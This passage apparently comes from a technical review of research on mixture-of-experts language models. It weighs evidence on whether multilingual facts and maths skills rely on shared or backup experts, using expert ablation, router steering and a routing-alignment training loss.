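Two of their observations support this reading, though neither is decisive. Switching off a question's experts had much less effect when the model had answered correctly in over 80% of the languages, as one would expect if well-known facts have more backups. However, the test is also less able to pick the right experts when the model answered wrongly in only a few languages, because it has little to compare against. It should have the same difficulty with facts known in very few languages, yet the researchers saw no clear drop in the effect there, which favours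 redundancy. But the model may hold such facts so weakly that switching off even a poorly chosen set of experts disrupts them.

They also observed that some wrong answers became right, in 3% to 4% of cases. Repeating a question or slightly changing the prompt alters about 1% to 2% of results. They infer that the model sometimes reaches the fact by another route when its usual one is blocked, and that the same must happen with answers that were right all along. But random experts produced as many of these gains as the selected ones. The gains are therefore weak evidence for an organised backup, since any disturbance might change a wrong answer to a right one when the model is close to undecided.

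The method could also have missed experts that matter. It excludes the outer layers and the general-purpose experts, and it never switches off GLM's always-on experts or any attention block. The limit of 25 is probably not the reason, because raising it to 65 hardly changed the success rate. To test for backups, an experimenter could find cases where the model still answers correctly after the first group of experts is switched off, record which experts the router selects in their place, and switch those off too. If the model then failed, but still answered correctly with an equal number of random experts switched off instead, the second group would be a backup.

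Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn also tried the reverse, raising the router scores of a question's experts in every language to correct the wrong answers, but saw no improvement. They call the experts "necessary, but not sufficient" and suggest that the hidden state in the failing languages lacks information that the experts need. The result would fit a model that doesn't recognise the subject's name in Korean, since routing to the right expert wouldn't identify the subject. It would fit equally well if the experts help to write an answer once the model has settled on it. "Necessary" is also too strong for the group as a whole, because so many answers stayed correct without them. The attempt was brief, so a better way of activating the experts might still work.

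### Steering languages towards the same experts

Activating experts has also raised accuracy across whole subjects. Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues used English text to identify "maths experts". In Qwen, these were experts whose share of active tokens was at least 30 percentage points higher in maths problems than in general text. Raising the router scores of the 22 maths experts in Qwen's middle layers increased its average accuracy on problems in ten other languages from 76.4% to 78.0%. With settings tuned for each model, accuracy rose from 57.5% to 58.9% in Phi-3.5-MoE and from 68.9% to 71.5% in GPT-OSS. English accuracy fell slightly in all three models, so the change didn't simply make them better at maths. Similar steering on medical questions raised accuracy by 0.7 to 1.0 points.

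They also report that none of the maths or medicine experts were among the experts specialised for non-English text, and infer that language and subject knowledge are separate. The lack of overlap is weak evidence for this because the lists are so short. Even if 100 of the 3,584 experts in Qwen's middle layers were specialised for non-English text, we would expect fewer than one of the 22 maths experts to be among them by chance.

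In *RA-MoE*, Deng, Wu and colleagues (2026) identified the maths experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite separately for English, Chinese and Spanish, taking the top eight of 64 experts in each middle layer. Two languages shared about five of the eight, compared with one expected by chance, while English maths and English exam questions on other subjects shared fewer than one. The overlap is good evidence that languages share experts for a task, though part of it may come from the digits and equations that appear in maths solutions in any language. It doesn't show whether languages share experts for single facts.

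If shared routing helps, training could encourage it. Bandarkar, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment for Decoder-Only Models Using MoE Routers*, gave four models 200,000 texts in each target language, together with English translations. They trained the models to reduce

L = L_text + αL_routing

where L_text measures how badly the model predicts the text in the target language, and L_routing measures how far its average routing weights in the middle layers differ from those for the English translation. The constant α sets the balance between the two. Over 14 combinations of model and language, this did better than training on L_text alone in 13 and equally well in one, with an average gain of 0.9 points on a range of tests.

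The change extends beyond the routers' choices. Qwen's hidden states also became more similar to the English ones, and training only the routers matched or beat ordinary training in just three of the 14 combinations. It is less clear whether the meaning of the translations matters. Pairing each text with an unrelated English sentence would test whether the models benefit from matching content or only from routing more like English in general.

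The gains also don't show that facts became available in more languages. Bandarkar, Peng and colleagues expected tasks that depend on knowledge or reasoning to benefit more than translation and reading comprehension, but their results don't clearly show this. When Gaber and colleagues aligned hidden states in training, facts still hardly transferred between languages. Running XICI's questions before and after the routing training would test more directly whether the model now used the same experts, and gave the same answer, in Thai or Telugu for a question it had previously answered only in English.
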